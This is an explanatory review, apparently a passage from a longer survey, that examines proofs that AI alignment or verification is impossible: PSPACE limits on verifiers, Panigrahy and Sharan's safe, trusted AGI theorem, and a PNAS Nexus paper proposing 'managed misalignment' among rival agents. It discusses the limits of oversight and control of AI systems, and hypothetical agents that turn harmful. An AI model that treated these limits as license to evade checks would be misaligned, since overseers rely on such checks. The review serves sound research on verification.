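Agarwal argued that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. Gumbau Mezquita claims to prove this for finite systems, arguing that specifications for a self-improving AI need partial fixed-point logic, which adds unrestricted repetition to first-order logic. On finite structures whose elements are in a fixed order, this logic expresses exactly the properties in PSPACE. Some specifications are therefore PSPACE-complete to check, so no polynomial-time verifier is right about all of them unless P equals PSPACE.

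Gumbau Mezquita asserts that alignment needs such a strong logic but does not prove it. If a system's states are listed one by one, a much weaker logic can express "no harmful state is reachable", and an algorithm can check this in time polynomial in the length of the list. But the list doubles in length with each bit of memory. Measured against the number of bits of memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the conclusion about polynomial time holds for general-purpose verifiers if P differs from PSPACE. That assumption is safe because PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP.

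On the same assumption, however, the paper claims that some specifications have no *sub-exponential* verification procedure. This does not follow, because running times such as 2 to the power √n lie between polynomial and exponential, and a proof that P differs from PSPACE would not exclude them. PSPACE-completeness does not exclude them either. For example, if an algorithm solves a PSPACE-complete problem in about 2ⁿ steps, we can lengthen every input from n symbols to n² by adding blanks. The new problem is still PSPACE-complete, because adding the blanks takes only polynomial time. For an input of the new length N, the algorithm needs only about 2 to the power √N steps.

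A discovery in October 2026 showed how much the two claims can differ. Many results in complexity theory rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT with n variables has no sub-exponential algorithm. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in Lean. For any c above 0, its algorithm takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. Aaronson (2026) gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). 3-SAT is NP-complete, and whether it has a polynomial-time algorithm was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

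These algorithms will not help anyone verify a neural network. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the techniques that practical SAT solvers already use. So a proof that a sub-exponential method exists can have as little practical use as a proof that no polynomial method exists.

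Gumbau Mezquita also describes checking a single fixed structure as PSPACE-hard. But a complexity class measures how the work grows with the size of the input, and a single structure with a single specification has one answer. The paper's illustration, chess, has the same problem, because chess on an ordinary board is one finite game. Its generalisation to N × N boards is PSPACE-complete if the rules limit the length of a game to a polynomial in N, and harder without such a limit. Both results are about perfect play, though, and a supervisor that only has to stop illegal moves has an easy task on a board of any size.

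The paper's thesis is that "expressivity sufficient to be useful is expressivity sufficient to be unverifiable". Experience with software suggests otherwise. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that Rice's theorem rules out understanding programs in general, yet people knew how most well-designed programs worked. With neural networks, he adds, people can mostly only look at inputs and outputs. The operating system kernel seL4 has been verified even though it is written in a Turing-complete language, while nobody can verify a language model with a fixed context, which is not Turing-complete. The problem seems to be opacity more than expressivity. Gumbau Mezquita grants that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will ever misbehave undetected.

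### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

A related impossibility result allows the system to abstain, so it does not depend on demanding a verdict in every case. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use these definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may output "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
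- A system is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has a non-zero chance of solving that instance.

They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The task is to verify that a program stops on every input. For a system A that always finishes and uses no randomness, the proof constructs a program G that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "stops on every input", and otherwise stops. If A is safe, it never gives that answer about G, because the answer would be false, so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can use this reasoning to prove that G stops on every input. Since A can never give this answer itself, it is not an AGI.

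Every sound verifier has a gap of this kind. Panigrahy and Sharan add the interpretation that the gap is one way the system falls short of people.

Their full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. G now takes a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same pair and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise, G stops at once. Checking a record takes finite time even if A might run forever, and G runs P only when A has certified P, so G always stops if A is safe.

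Suppose that some run of A certified G. Given its own text and the record of that run, G would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible for any finite output. An unsafe system could still certify G, although Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can. The certificate would be false, because G would call itself again and again without returning anything. The theorem still holds because its proof needs only that no safe system can certify G.

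Reductions extend the result to planning and to finding routes through a graph. The states of a program's run become positions, its steps become moves, and the halting state becomes the goal. In a version for finite problems, for any T there is a graph of size T with no route to the goal. This can be proved in a few lines, but a safe, trusted system that runs for slightly fewer than T steps must output "don't know".

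Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their definitions are strict and that real deployments may rely on more practical ones. In the 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, they replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". "Accurate" is the better word because a system that never makes a false claim can still do harm. They also extended the proof to cover verifying that a program never enters a harmful state, and defined trust relative to a group of people.

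With this last change, a system could lose its human-level status because someone began to trust it, even though its abilities stayed the same. If nobody trusts A, nobody has the proof that G stops, so A's failure to certify G does not count against it. The shortfall is also specific to A, since a second AI system that assumes A is accurate can certify G without contradiction. Because G reacts only to the verdict, A could also output "don't know" and attach the proof, and its users would then know that G stops. One possible escape is to retrain A to handle G. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that the retrained system has a new contrary program.

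Weaker definitions of human-level reasoning or trust remove the conflict. If human-level reasoning means matching people on nearly all tasks, a system can fail on a few programs that refer to itself and still meet the definition. If people trust A to be right only 99.9% of the time, they can no longer prove that G stops, because A might be wrong about G.

Panigrahy and Sharan do consider one weaker form of accuracy, a kind of calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p above 0, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. Their program estimates p by running A many times on the program's own text, then loops if the estimate is above one half and halts if it is below. If p is 0.6, the program halts with a probability of at most 0.01. Every p above 0 is too far from the program's halting probability, so a calibrated A never answers "halts", and the program then halts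 with a probability of at least 0.99.

The theorem goes slightly further and states that A must always abstain, but the proof does not establish this, because the definition would still let A answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. A bigger limitation is that the definition applies to each program separately. Forecasters are usually called calibrated if about 70% of the events they consider 70% likely happen, and one contrary program would hardly affect that average.

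### Convergence and managed misalignment

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, April 2026) claims in its abstract to prove that misalignment is inevitable. The paper also reports experiments on language models and proposes letting differently misaligned AI systems keep one another in check. An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, 2025), had already called full alignment mathematically impossible for Turing-complete systems.

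The proof, in a separate document titled *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, concerns convergence. An agent converges if its output for every input eventually settles as the agent adapts. Given T and x, the proof constructs an agent that simulates T on x. The agent's outputs keep changing until the simulation ends, then stay constant. The agent converges if and only if T halts on x, so no algorithm can decide convergence for all agents. The construction is sound, but the text describes it as a reduction *to* the halting problem rather than *from* it, the same mistake that Melo and colleagues and Nayebi make.

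Convergence and alignment are different properties. For example, an agent could alternate between "good morning" and "good afternoon" while it simulates T on x, then output only "good morning" if the simulation ends. No algorithm can decide for every T and x whether this agent will converge, but it is clearly harmless. An agent that always outputs the forbidden string converges immediately but is not aligned.

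Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend their conclusion from the agents they construct to "any LLM AI agent", which repeats the step from a result about all programs to a claim about one. They then infer that steering an AI is also impossible, with the "same proof working in both directions". But the agent in their proof is easy to steer, because adding a counter that fixes its output after a thousand rounds makes it converge whatever T does.

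News reports repeated the broad conclusion. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* says the mathematics makes perfect guaranteed alignment impossible. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* calls the proof the sharpest statement of the argument to date, though Alfonseca and colleagues' older proof at least concerns harm.

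"Managed misalignment" is the proposal to run many AI agents with different principles so that no single agent dominates. One might maximise good outcomes, another follow rules and a third seek the truth. The group would have no central controller, because a controller would be another uncontrollable agent. But a group of agents running on computers is also a program. If undecidability made a single agent uncontrollable, it would make the group uncontrollable too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer many agents to one.

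The supplement gives a separate argument from probability. If the agents are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially with their number. For ten agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, it is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and it rises with every agent added. Which figure matters depends on whether the harmless agents can stop a harmful one. Independence is also doubtful for models trained on much the same text.

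The researchers staged ten ethical debates, on topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one setup, a human provoked models that the paper classes as proprietary, including ChatGPT and LLaMA. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, provoked other open models. The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, while the open ones often did, and the open models' comments fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning.

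Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience against harmful outcomes. However, the two arrangements differed both in who did the provoking and in which models took part, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Meta also publishes the weights of LLaMA, the most easily influenced model in the proprietary group. The experiments measured how much opinions varied but did not test whether a varied group of agents would stop a member from doing harm.
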